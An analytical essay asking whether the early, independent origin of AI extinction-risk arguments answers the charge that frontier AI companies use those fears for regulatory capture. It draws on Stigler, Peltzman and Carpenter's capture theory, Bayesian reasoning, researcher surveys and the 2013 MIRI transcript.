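# Does the independent origin of AI risk arguments answer the charge of regulatory capture?

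## What the capture charge claims and how capture theory tests it

The capture charge is that AI companies promote talk of catastrophic risk for their own advantage, above all to obtain favourable regulation. Its main targets are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The usual defence, the origin reply, is that researchers made the arguments about risk before these companies existed, and that many of the people now giving warnings held the same views when they had nothing to sell.

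Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Most people who take it seriously fear that developers will build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to make those systems pursue their intended goals.

An exchange from October 2023 shows how the capture charge and the reply to it can address different points. Andrew Ng, who cofounded the research team Google Brain, told *The Australian Financial Review* that the largest technology firms were spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to bring on strict rules and shut out competitors, Business Insider reported. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the methods behind modern AI, answered on X in a post that SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted on 31 October. He called Ng's view a conspiracy theory and pointed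 out, as evidence against it, that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, sided with Ng, but on different grounds. He said Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another senior researcher who had taken up the warnings, were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open-source code, according to Business Insider.

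Hinton's fact is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only people on a company payroll believe in the danger. Against LeCun it does nothing, because the word "inadvertently" already allows for Hinton's honesty. Nor does it tell us much about what executives at the large companies wanted, which was Ng's subject. (LeCun had an interest of his own. Meta gave its models away, and a ban on open models would have hurt it.)

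Companies answer in the same way. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for regulation of the most powerful models, including their own, and reporters asked what the companies had to gain. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, an Anthropic spokesperson replies that the company has been calling for regulation for several years. This is evidence that the company has been consistent, but a firm can also spend years calling for a rule it stands to profit from.

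### Four claims inside the charge

Critics who speak of capture may mean any of four things, and some switch between them within a paragraph. Separating them helps because different evidence is relevant to each.

The origin claim, that companies invented the risk arguments, is false because the arguments came first. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly improve themselves, from a 1966 paper by I. J. Good through Vernor Vinge's writing in 1993 to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. DeepMind, the oldest of today's leading AI laboratories, was founded in 2010. Few critics seem to hold the origin claim in earnest, though the science writer Philip Ball comes close. The subtitle of his *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes the danger as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Yet Ball also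 credits Bostrom's book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and adds that the industry now seems to believe its own myth. His complaint is about who spread the story and who set the terms of the debate, and showing that the arguments are older than the companies does not answer it.

The motive claim is that company leaders do not believe the warnings they give. Evidence on this could come from private letters, from statements made before there was money in the subject, or from a costly signal, meaning an act too expensive for an insincere speaker to imitate, such as giving up valuable shares in order to speak. The origin reply is strongest against this claim. The blogger Scott Alexander set the reply out at length in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), and much of his evidence was what particular executives had said years earlier. Some of the harshest critics do not make the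 motive claim. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings. Biography can prove only so much, though, because a company also has investors, lawyers and lobbyists, and the founder's opinions in 2013 are poor evidence of theirs.

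The use claim is that companies now use the arguments to gain advantage, whoever first made them and whether or not the companies believe them. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, makes this claim with little else added in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Coxon had written that the fear inside the laboratories was no marketing stunt. Serazio answers that a real warning can also be an advertisement, and that the warnings of Coxon and Amodei help to sell the technology, "intentional or not". In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti goes further in both what he concedes and what he alleges. He grants that many researchers at the frontier companies have an "almost religious belief" in the coming of superintelligence, and he accuses would-be regulators, industry leaders among them, of pushing to keep the technology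 in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". More proof that the researchers are sincere would not answer Petti, because their sincerity is part of what worries him.

To test the use claim, one has to examine a company's conduct through the text of the bills it supported, its lobbying records, and the costs of compliance for firms of different sizes. The journalist Judd Legum begins to do this in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum 2026), where he compares Amodei's alarming forecast with the measures Amodei asked for and finds the measures "relatively toothless". One may disagree with his judgment of the measures, but he is examining the right kind of evidence.

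The last claim, the falsity claim, is that the risk is unreal or exaggerated because companies gain from talk of it. This inference is weak. Let $R$ be the proposition that the risk is real and $W$ the event that a company warns of it. Suppose, at worst, that the company would issue the warning whether or not the risk is real, so that $P(W \mid R) = P(W \mid \text{not } R)$. Then by Bayes' rule $P(R \mid W) = P(R)$, so the warning should leave one's belief in the risk unchanged. The company's profit motive is therefore not a reason to lower that probability. The warning would lower it only if the company were *more* likely to warn when the risk is unreal, and it is hard to see why it would be.

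Self-interest does justify giving less weight to what companies say. The technology critic Paris Marx asks for roughly this in the opening of *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026), where he advises caution towards the industry's warnings and doubts that its members are the most trustworthy narrators. His headline goes considerably further. Trusting companies less does not weaken arguments that don't rest on their word. Critics need to challenge those arguments on their merits, which they can do without a theory of anyone's motives. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) rejects Coxon's forecast outright but defends Coxon against what Marcus sees as attempted character assassination.

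### The alleged gains

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways companies are said to benefit from talk of existential risk. The list relies largely on journalism and commentary, so it is best read as a set of allegations. Four of them matter most.

The first part of the charge is that companies get favourable rules, by which critics mean at least three different things. The first is influence over officials, who will turn to the companies for advice if the danger is enormous and only the companies understand it. The second is red tape that large firms can afford and small ones cannot. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of invoking unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. The third is escape from regulation, where a company calls loudly for rules on some future superintelligence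 while its present products go unregulated. The second and third are hard to reconcile, because one needs a strict law that reaches many firms and the other needs a narrow law that covers almost nothing now on sale. Both could be true of different companies, or of one company in different years, but a critic who alleges both at once needs to explain how they are compatible.

Warnings that AI could destroy civilisation also publicise the product, because they imply that it is powerful and therefore, as Serazio remarks, able to handle routine work such as office email. Bristow and colleagues add that newspapers and broadcasters profit from frightening stories too, so the companies may need to do little to get this publicity.

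The third gain is investment. Critics mentioned it with the most urgency in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The Associated Press connected the companies' warnings with their need for new capital before those listings. But the warnings could also deter investors, because a company that describes its own product as a possible cause of extinction gives them reason to expect bans, lawsuits and delay.

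The fourth is attention drawn away from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside present dangers, such as AI in weapons that already kill people. Bristow and colleagues mention copyright and surveillance. They also list recruitment, because ambitious people like to work on something momentous.

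Of these, only the first is clearly regulatory capture in the ordinary sense, though the fourth may be too if it leads lawmakers to leave present harms alone. A company that raises its share price by frightening people may be doing something objectionable, but this need not involve a regulator. Seeking publicity or investment is therefore "capture" only in a loose sense, and the theory that follows explains little about it.

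### Capture theory: Stigler, Peltzman and Carpenter

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The modern theory begins with the economist George Stigler's article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Stigler proposed that firms seek regulation, whereas economists had commonly treated it as a remedy for market failures that governments impose on firms for the public good. "As a rule," he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which also gets most of the benefit. The state can do things for a firm that the firm cannot do for itself, such as paying it a subsidy, keeping its prices up, hindering the makers of substitutes and keeping out new competitors. His example of keeping out competitors was the American Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

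Stigler argued that voters tolerate this because each of them loses too little to fight it. If a rule takes one dollar a year from each of 100 million customers and gives the money to five firms, each firm gains 20 million dollars a year. The firms will pay for lobbyists, lawyers and campaign contributions to get that money, while customers have little reason to spend an afternoon reading a bill to save a dollar.

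Stigler's theory doesn't require anyone to believe that a regulation is right. Firms want money, politicians want votes and funds, and moral campaigners hardly appear. Bruce Yandle later included such campaigners in his theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", where bootleggers are the people who want a rule for profit and Baptists are those who want the same rule on moral grounds.

Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, corrected the theory in 1976 on another point. If industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, they ought to get everything they want, and they plainly don't. Peltzman modelled a regulator who seeks political support. Write that support as $M(p, \pi)$, where $p$ is the price that customers pay and $\pi$ the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises and grows as profit grows. Profit in turn depends on price, $\pi = f(p)$, and climbs until it peaks at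 the price a monopolist would choose. The regulator does best where

$$-\frac{M_p}{M_\pi} = f'(p),$$

that is, where the support lost among customers through a slightly higher price just equals the support won from firms. At the monopolist's price $f'(p)$ is zero. A small cut there costs the firms almost nothing and pleases every customer, so a regulator in search of support will always make it. By similar reasoning the regulator will usually stop short of the fully competitive price, at which firms earn no excess profit. The outcome lies in between, and no group gets everything.

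If an AI company opposed half the clauses of a law and lost on some of them, that outcome doesn't show whether capture occurred. Peltzman's theory predicts a partial victory, but ordinary democratic bargaining also ends in compromise.

"The industry" is too broad a category here, because a rule can enrich some firms at the expense of others. Economists say a firm is "raising rivals' costs" when it gains from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself. Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave the idea its standard form in 1983. A firm can benefit from a cost that falls on everybody if the cost weakens its competitors enough to let it raise its price by more than its own average cost rises. A compulsory audit costing 5 million dollars a year would take 0.05 per cent of revenue from a company with revenue of 10 billion dollars, but half the revenue of a company with 10 million. Ng's accusation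 was roughly that large AI firms were seeking this kind of advantage. Whether they would get it depends on whom the rule covers. SiliconANGLE reported that Elon Musk, replying to Ng in the same week of 2023, said the danger lay in computing clusters costing billions and not in "some startup in a garage". A law based on that distinction would exempt the startup from the audit, and the large firms' advantage over small ones would shrink or disappear.

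Stigler and Peltzman explain why one should expect capture. They are less helpful when somebody has to show that it happened in a given case, and the temptation then is to find a rule that a company likes and stop there. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter objected to this habit in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a volume he edited with David Moss. Firms sometimes like good rules. An airline gains when safety inspections persuade people to fly, and so do the passengers. Carpenter therefore asks anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

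1. State a model of the public interest, open to challenge, from which one can say what policy ought to have been.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show action and intent by the industry that could plausibly have caused the shift.

For a licence to train large AI models, the first step depends on how dangerous the models are. If powerful models could kill very large numbers of people, a strict licence may serve the public even though it makes three companies rich. If they could not, the same licence is a barrier to entry with a persuasive justification. A critic therefore cannot assume the risk away and then offer the companies' profit as proof of capture, because the conclusion would rest on that assumption rather than on the profit. A defender likewise cannot take the danger for granted.

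The second step is to compare the actual policy with the one that would otherwise have been adopted. This is difficult for much of the AI debate because many proposals never became law. A failed attempt at capture is still worth exposing, but it should not be counted as capture. Carpenter also recognises "corrosive" capture, in which an industry works to weaken or remove rules. A company that publicly warns of extinction but privately lobbies against binding duties would fit this description, and someone looking only for barriers to entry would miss it.

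He and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation at all, while weak capture means the industry has shaped a rule in its own favor but the rule still does more good than harm. Much discussion of capture in AI treats any sign of company influence as a reason to have no law, as though all capture were strong.

None of Carpenter's three steps depends on who first had the idea. An industry can take up a proposal from a university seminar as easily as one from its own lobbyists, and any resulting shift in policy is the same. His requirement of intent does not support the origin reply either, at least on the natural reading, because a chief executive who sincerely believes that licences will save lives still intends to obtain them. Sincerity would matter a good deal on a stricter reading, which requires the company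 to mean to profit at the public's expense. But a firm could then escape the charge by persuading itself that its interests and the public's coincide, which is rarely difficult for people with a large stake in the matter.

However, the origin of the arguments is somewhat relevant. If people with no stake reached the same conclusion independently, that is some reason to include the danger in one's model of the public interest. And if those people were the ones who persuaded the legislators, the companies may not have caused the shift.

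One form of the charge fits Carpenter's scheme poorly. In the same 2013 volume, the legal scholar James Kwak described "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see the world as people in the industry do because they share their background and admire them, even if nobody lobbies for anything in particular. Ball's complaint that the AI industry has achieved a "narrative capture" is of this kind. Oldenburg and Papyshev offer some support for this idea. They compared one programmatic text from each of three camps and argued that a story about inevitable superintelligence narrows the policies people consider towards central control by experts. Their text for the existential-risk camp came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit organisation that wants AI development halted or strictly limited. So the narrowing, if it happens, could benefit a few large companies that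 played no part in writing the story. A comparison of three texts cannot show that the story changed any regulator's decisions.

### Five questions for each case

Carpenter's standard requires evidence for every step, which few historical episodes provide. The following questions are a rougher test, but they apply as easily to a liquor law or a chemicals treaty as to an AI bill.

1. Who began the cause? This tests the origin claim.
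2. When did companies join? A firm that took up a cause while it was unprofitable has better evidence of sincerity than one that arrived along with the market. A late change of position also invites the question of what had changed, which may be the science or may be the firm's prospects.
3. What exactly did they ask for? "Regulation" is too vague to be an answer. A licence, a disclosure duty and a tax burden different people, and a company may praise a cause in general while it works to soften the particular bill. The name for that outcome is co-optation, the absorption of a cause by an interest that then weakens or redirects what the cause demands.
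4. Who stood to gain? The answer has to name firms, because a rule that raises rivals' costs has losers inside the industry, and those losers often finance the opposition. They may be right about the rule all the same.
5. Did the concern prove sound? Without an answer there is no model of the public interest to measure the policy against. For the older cases, time has mostly supplied one. For extinction from AI it has not, and the people who must decide on the rules cannot wait for it.

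## The argument from independent origin, as made in October 2026

Scott Alexander published the fullest recent statement of the origin reply on 15 October 2026, five weeks after Coxon resigned. He disputes three of the gains that critics allege: publicity, distraction from present harms, and favourable rules, which is the most popular allegation. He calls all three stories "clearly false". He argues first that experts with no tie to the big companies worry as much as the people who work there. He then says that the leaders who warn today gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and in some cases before there was an industry. Finally, he argues that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

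### Experts outside the companies

The main evidence for the first argument is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which received answers from 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

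Such figures depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 the same project surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked about extinction in several ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one of the plainer wordings drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 2024 figure of "over half" is therefore at or just above the top of the 2023 range. Opinion may have moved in a year, or the wording may explain the difference. Either way, many researchers take the possibility seriously, though the typical respondent in 2023 thought it unlikely.

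The results also depend on who answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the 2023 survey together with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and ranks AI with nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity. The worry is that people with a cause are running the poll. Grace, who has led the survey four times since 2016, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underrated it because they misunderstand its method. Self-selection can change these figures a lot. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, where the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, the median answer to an adapted version of the 2023 question was between 40 and 60 per cent. Grace and colleagues drew their sample from conference papers, which is a much better method, even if worried researchers are somewhat more likely to reply.

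A larger gap in the argument is that Alexander supports "just as concerned" with a single figure for a mixed group, when the comparison needs separate figures for researchers inside and outside the companies. Employers do seem to make a difference on some questions. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which those in industry were more willing than academics to let companies train models on any publicly available data, a question in which the companies have a financial interest. The survey's organisers also complained that a few powerful people, some of them heads of AI companies, were drowning out a wide range of views. So even if most of a profession holds an opinion sincerely, the companies can still decide which opinions the public hears, and that is what critics such as Ball object to.

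Still, the concern outside the companies is real and appears to be growing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development, which goes well beyond asking for more safety research.

Alexander also says that Hinton quit his job at Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and then that neither Hinton nor Bengio "was affiliated with a major AI company". As worded, the second claim is wrong about Hinton, who had worked at Google since it bought his small firm in 2013. He has been independent since he left, but he speaks as a former insider. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, fits the description better.

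Both men took up the cause publicly in 2023, when OpenAI was seven years old and ChatGPT was already famous. This makes the first two arguments hard to combine, because the celebrated scientists who are independent of the companies came late, and the executives who came early are not independent. The people who were both early and outside the companies were theorists such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, who carry less weight with most computer scientists than Hinton does.

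Former employees make up the rest of the list. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, and Alexander quotes an old remark in which he put the odds of doom at about even. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports his more recent view that there is "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him shares worth 2 million dollars. OpenAI later dropped the threat to the shares, but his refusal is still a costly signal because he expected to lose them when he made it. A person who thought the danger was invented would have signed. Coxon probably gave up more. These sacrifices are very good evidence that the people who made them believe the danger is real, but much weaker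 evidence about the beliefs of executives who stayed and kept their shares.

The argument from outside experts weakens the falsity claim most, because many professionals would still be on record as worried if every company statement on the subject were set aside. It also makes the motive claim somewhat less plausible, since a chief executive could easily believe what half the field believes. It hardly affects the origin claim, because academics who answered a survey in 2024 could have picked up the worry from company publicity. It does not weaken the use claim, because a firm that wanted to exploit the fear would benefit if independent scientists shared it.

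### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's second argument centres on a conversation on 27 October 2013, of which MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI. They spoke with Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. OpenAI was founded two years later. Alexander gives the date and Amodei's job correctly.

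But these were not "the exact same warnings". Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, and Amodei spent much of the day arguing the less alarming side. In an example Yudkowsky gave, programmers build an AI that makes people happy, and in every test it does so by making them smile. Once it is powerful enough, it finds it can produce smiles directly, and it fills the world with smiling faces that have nobody behind them. Amodei thought this would be a "very strangely written AI", because it would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile, yet would have an absurdly brittle goal. According to MIRI's summary of the disagreements, he and Steinhardt found this whole class of failures implausible.

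He had other doubts. He suggested that perhaps a large share of the AIs that could end the world would first make some crippling mistake about how the world works, so safety and competence would tend to go together. He and Steinhardt expected people could look inside a question-answering AI without too much difficulty. He and Karnofsky also thought it fairly easy to rally people behind safety, but Yudkowsky flatly denied this.

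Amodei wasn't dismissive, however. He accepted that an AI with a worthless goal was possible in principle. He called it dangerous for an AI to include people's reactions to its advice in its plans. When Yudkowsky imagined a machine predicting that tiny robots would consume the Earth if its owners turned it off, Amodei said the owners should turn it off anyway.

The transcript shows that Amodei took the subject seriously enough to argue about it for most of a day when he had nothing to sell. This is better evidence of sincerity than the story Alexander tells in that nobody preparing a reputation as a prophet would have left such a sceptical record. But it is also worse evidence in one respect, because Amodei must have come to his stronger fears later, when he already worked in the industry. The progress of AI after 2013 is an obvious explanation for the change, and I would guess the main one,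 but by then he also had a professional stake in the subject.

Amodei's statements from 2017 predate Anthropic, but he was already working in the industry, at OpenAI. In July he told jefftk that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve problems that AI has today (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017). In a podcast that month, quoted by Alexander, he said he feared that companies would neglect safety in a race, and that he hoped to persuade them to cooperate. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy adviser. According to a *New Yorker* article cited in Alexander's post, Hedley showed OpenAI's executives slides about a coalition of AI laboratories that might one day work with an international body like NATO. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

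Slides for an internal meeting are good evidence of motive because they weren't written to impress the public. They also suggest that colleagues in one small organisation wanted different things, so anyone who makes the motive claim should say whom they mean. But a critic could also cite the slides, because they propose that a few leading laboratories act together with official backing, which is very nearly what people who fear consolidation have in mind. The proposal would look the same to an excluded competitor whether or not its author was honest.

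Sam Altman's record is harder to fit to the argument. The journalist Garrison Lovely traced it in late 2024 in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying that he did not think we would all go extinct, and his September 2024 essay did not mention extinction. Lovely blames pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as the company grew, though he allows that Altman may simply have changed his mind. The 2015 post is good evidence of what Altman believed at the time. Someone who makes the use claim can accept that and still observe that he moved from alarm, which helped OpenAI recruit idealists, to calm, which helped once it had customers.

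An employee at one of the leading companies, who had discussed the matter with "basically everyone relevant", told Lovely that the founders' concern about AI risk was usually genuine. In a resignation thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon describes executives who choose milder words for the press than they use among colleagues.

Early statements refute the origin claim, if it had not been refuted already, and seriously weaken the motive claim, more for some executives than for others. They bear less on the falsity claim. A biophysicist's views in 2013 are hardly evidence about the AI systems of 2026, though they do count against the idea that profit produced the belief. Early statements have almost no bearing on the use claim.

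### Would the plot be foolish?

Of Alexander's three arguments, only the third directly addresses the claim that companies use warnings of extinction to gain an advantage, and it is not about origins. If the warnings bring a company no advantage, the company cannot be using them to gain one.

Lovely's essay contains the best evidence for this. He reasoned that if fear of extinction served the technology giants, their chief executives ought to be spreading it, so he looked up what they had said. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, thought it overhyped, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Among the current heads of the giants, Lovely found only Elon Musk saying outright that AI threatened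 humanity's existence. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 hoping to quieten him, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. He evidently expected such talk to bring regulation he didn't want.

This refutes the idea that "Big Tech" as a bloc promotes the fear, but it is less effective against a charge aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. A strict licence for large models could have shrunk the market for Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who trains one, and wrecked Meta's strategy of giving its models away. If the licence raised rivals' costs, we would expect these rivals to dismiss the reasons for it. A single company can even be on both sides. A reader of Lovely's essay cited a paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker on the politics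 of open AI. It describes how GitHub, which Microsoft owns, lobbied for open-source AI, while OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested, argued that models above a certain threshold should not be open.

The word "plot" also gives the critic more to prove than necessary. Once other people have frightened legislators, a lobbyist preparing for a hearing can use their arguments without anyone having planned it years ahead. It would be a strange strategy for a company to invent a story in which its own product kills everybody and then wait for legislators to respond with a convenient licence, but the critic doesn't need to show that this happened.

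If warnings hurt a company, its willingness to issue them would be evidence against the motive claim. The harm cannot have been crippling, since OpenAI and Anthropic raised enormous sums while their leaders were giving the warnings. None of this affects the falsity claim, because whether warnings are good marketing has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

### How far independent origin moves the odds

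A short calculation shows why the same fact can destroy one claim and barely scratch another. Let $E$ be the fact that people outside the AI companies made the arguments before those companies existed, and let $H$ be the claim under test. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}.$$

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Start from even odds, so that $P(H)$ is 0.5 and cancels out. Under the origin claim, $E$ should be almost impossible. Give it a 2 per cent chance, to allow for errors in the historical record, and a 95 per cent chance if the origin claim is false. Then

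$$P(\text{origin claim} \mid E) = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.95} \approx 0.02.$$

The claim has gone from an even bet to about 2 per cent. For the use claim, suppose that $E$ had a 90 per cent chance if the claim is true and 95 per cent if it is false:

$$P(\text{use claim} \mid E) = \frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.95} \approx 0.49.$$

It has fallen by about one percentage point.

The 90 per cent is so high because a company can only borrow an argument that already exists, and it helps if there are also books that set it out and respected people who believe it. The remaining 10 per cent mostly covers the possibility that companies made up the arguments they now use. The 90 per cent could reasonably be higher, since an argument with honest advocates is more worth borrowing than one without. Swapping the 90 and the 95 *raises* the probability of the use claim to 51 per cent.

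The idea of government control as a remedy was also available in advance. In the 2013 conversation, Karnofsky remarked that when people had agreed in the past that a technology was dangerous, the government had often taken control of it. He thought powerful people would readily support caution once they heard that a technology had military implications. He did not get this idea from an AI company, though any AI company could have found it later in the transcript.

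The evidence relevant to the motive claim is more personal. Suppose a sincere leader has a 60 per cent chance of being on record with grave fears from before he had a company, and an insincere leader has a 20 per cent chance. Starting from even odds, such a record lowers the probability of the motive claim to 25 per cent. Now suppose the record shows only a serious but sceptical interest, like Amodei's in 2013, and that the chance of having such a record is 60 per cent for a sincere leader and 40 per cent for an insincere one. The probability then falls only to 40 per cent. Alexander's overstatement therefore weakens his case, although the evidence still supports it.

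### Origin, purpose and support

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false merely by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he hit on the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. The dream was no reason to believe in the ring, or to doubt it once chemists had other evidence.

Critics of the AI companies commit the fallacy when they infer the falsity claim directly from the companies' profits. Defenders can commit it too. Alexander mentions in passing that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth 3 billion dollars. If he means this to count against LeCun's opinion, he is making the argument from interest that he rejects when critics direct it at Amodei. Defenders make a more consequential mistake when they conclude from the arguments' honest origins that the companies must be using them honestly now.

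The origin of a belief can still affect how far we should trust it, though. If everyone who believed in the danger had been on a company payroll, their agreement would be worth very little as evidence, even though the belief could still be true. The origin reply removes that suspicion by showing that people whose pay did not depend on AI companies reached the belief too. Their agreement therefore retains whatever value expert opinion has on a question of this kind. The reply does not show that they reasoned well, since outsiders can all make the same mistake, particularly when they have read the same few books.

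Friedrich Nietzsche described the other mistake in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). In section 12 of the second essay, he criticises historians who find a purpose in punishment, such as revenge or deterrence, and then assume that people invented it for that purpose. He argues that why a thing came to exist is entirely separate from how people eventually use it, and that whoever gains power over an existing practice can reinterpret it and turn it to new ends. He then lists many purposes that punishment has served, from preventing further harm to providing a festival, while the procedure stayed much the same.

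The origin claim makes the historians' error by inferring that the companies invented the arguments because the arguments serve them. Defenders who press the origin reply against the use claim make the reverse inference, that the arguments cannot be serving the companies because the companies did not invent them. Nietzsche's point invalidates both inferences. It shows that the arguments' history cannot rule out a company having turned them to a new purpose, but not that any company has done so.

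*The Idea of a Critical Theory* (Raymond Geuss, 1981) distinguishes three ways in which critics attack a set of beliefs as ideology. They may object to the origin of the beliefs, for instance because people hold them from motives they could not admit to themselves, to their function, because they help to maintain unjustified power, or to their support, because the evidence is bad or the reasoning confused. The origin claim is an objection of the first kind, the use claim is one of the second, and the falsity claim is one of the third. The motive claim fits less neatly because it is about the speakers' honesty rather than the belief.

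A belief can be criticised for its function even if it is true and well supported. A locksmith who publicises a real wave of burglaries does nothing wrong, but the burglaries do not justify persuading the council to license only locksmiths who own his type of machine. Reason makes this kind of objection when it complains that fear of superintelligence is making AI "less transparent and more consolidated". Answering it requires showing that the fear does not have those effects, or that they are worth accepting for the sake of safety.

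In a later essay, "Nietzsche and Genealogy", Geuss contrasted genealogy with tracing a pedigree. A pedigree confers value on something by tracing it back to a source that had the value, through an unbroken series of steps that preserved it. His example is Agamemnon's sceptre in the *Iliad*, which came down from Zeus. The origin reply works like a pedigree when people use it to vouch for a company's present conduct. It identifies a respectable source, but a defender would also have to show that each step preserved the value as the argument passed from a nonprofit to a company's policy team.

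### Who paid the early researchers

The source was less detached than the phrase "nothing to gain" suggests. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It originally aimed to bring about superintelligent AI sooner, and turned to the dangers only as Yudkowsky changed his mind. Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, became one of its main donors, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, also donated. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research through the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

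Several of these donors also invested in AI companies. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through a Singularity Institute conference, and his fund invested early in their company. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. Musk helped found OpenAI in the same year as his safety donation. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which gave $30 million to OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, in 2017. He invested in Anthropic himself in 2021. Karnofsky, who by then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the 2017 grant. He later married Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and a cofounder of Anthropic.

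The funding history does not show that rich investors bought the arguments. Yudkowsky's first backers were paying for faster AI, not for warnings about it. Karnofsky came to the 2013 meeting as a critic of MIRI. Investors could also have made money from AI without funding warnings of extinction. Donors could, however, decide which sincere people had salaries and an audience. When an industry does this, it is called industrial selection, and it doesn't change anyone's mind. The term fits only loosely here because the early donors were individuals, most of whom had made their fortunes outside AI.

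The charge of regulatory capture fits the later period better. Akash, in *Akash's Shortform*, writes that AI companies and Open Philanthropy now supply a very large share of the money in AI safety, and that people who hope to work at a leading company avoid criticising it. These pressures discourage people from saying that a particular company is behaving badly, but not from saying that AI is dangerous. They would therefore leave the old arguments intact while reducing the number of proposals that companies dislike.

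The early researchers also had a non-financial stake. Alexander (2026) recalls in *Against SURA*, published two weeks after his defence of the companies, that until about 2023 the AI safety community thought a global pause unlikely. It mainly prepared for a race between AI companies, and wanted the safety-minded ones to be as far ahead as possible so that they could use their lead to make AI safe. Many of the people whose independence the argument from origin relies on therefore had a reason to want certain companies to win, even if they never owned shares in them.

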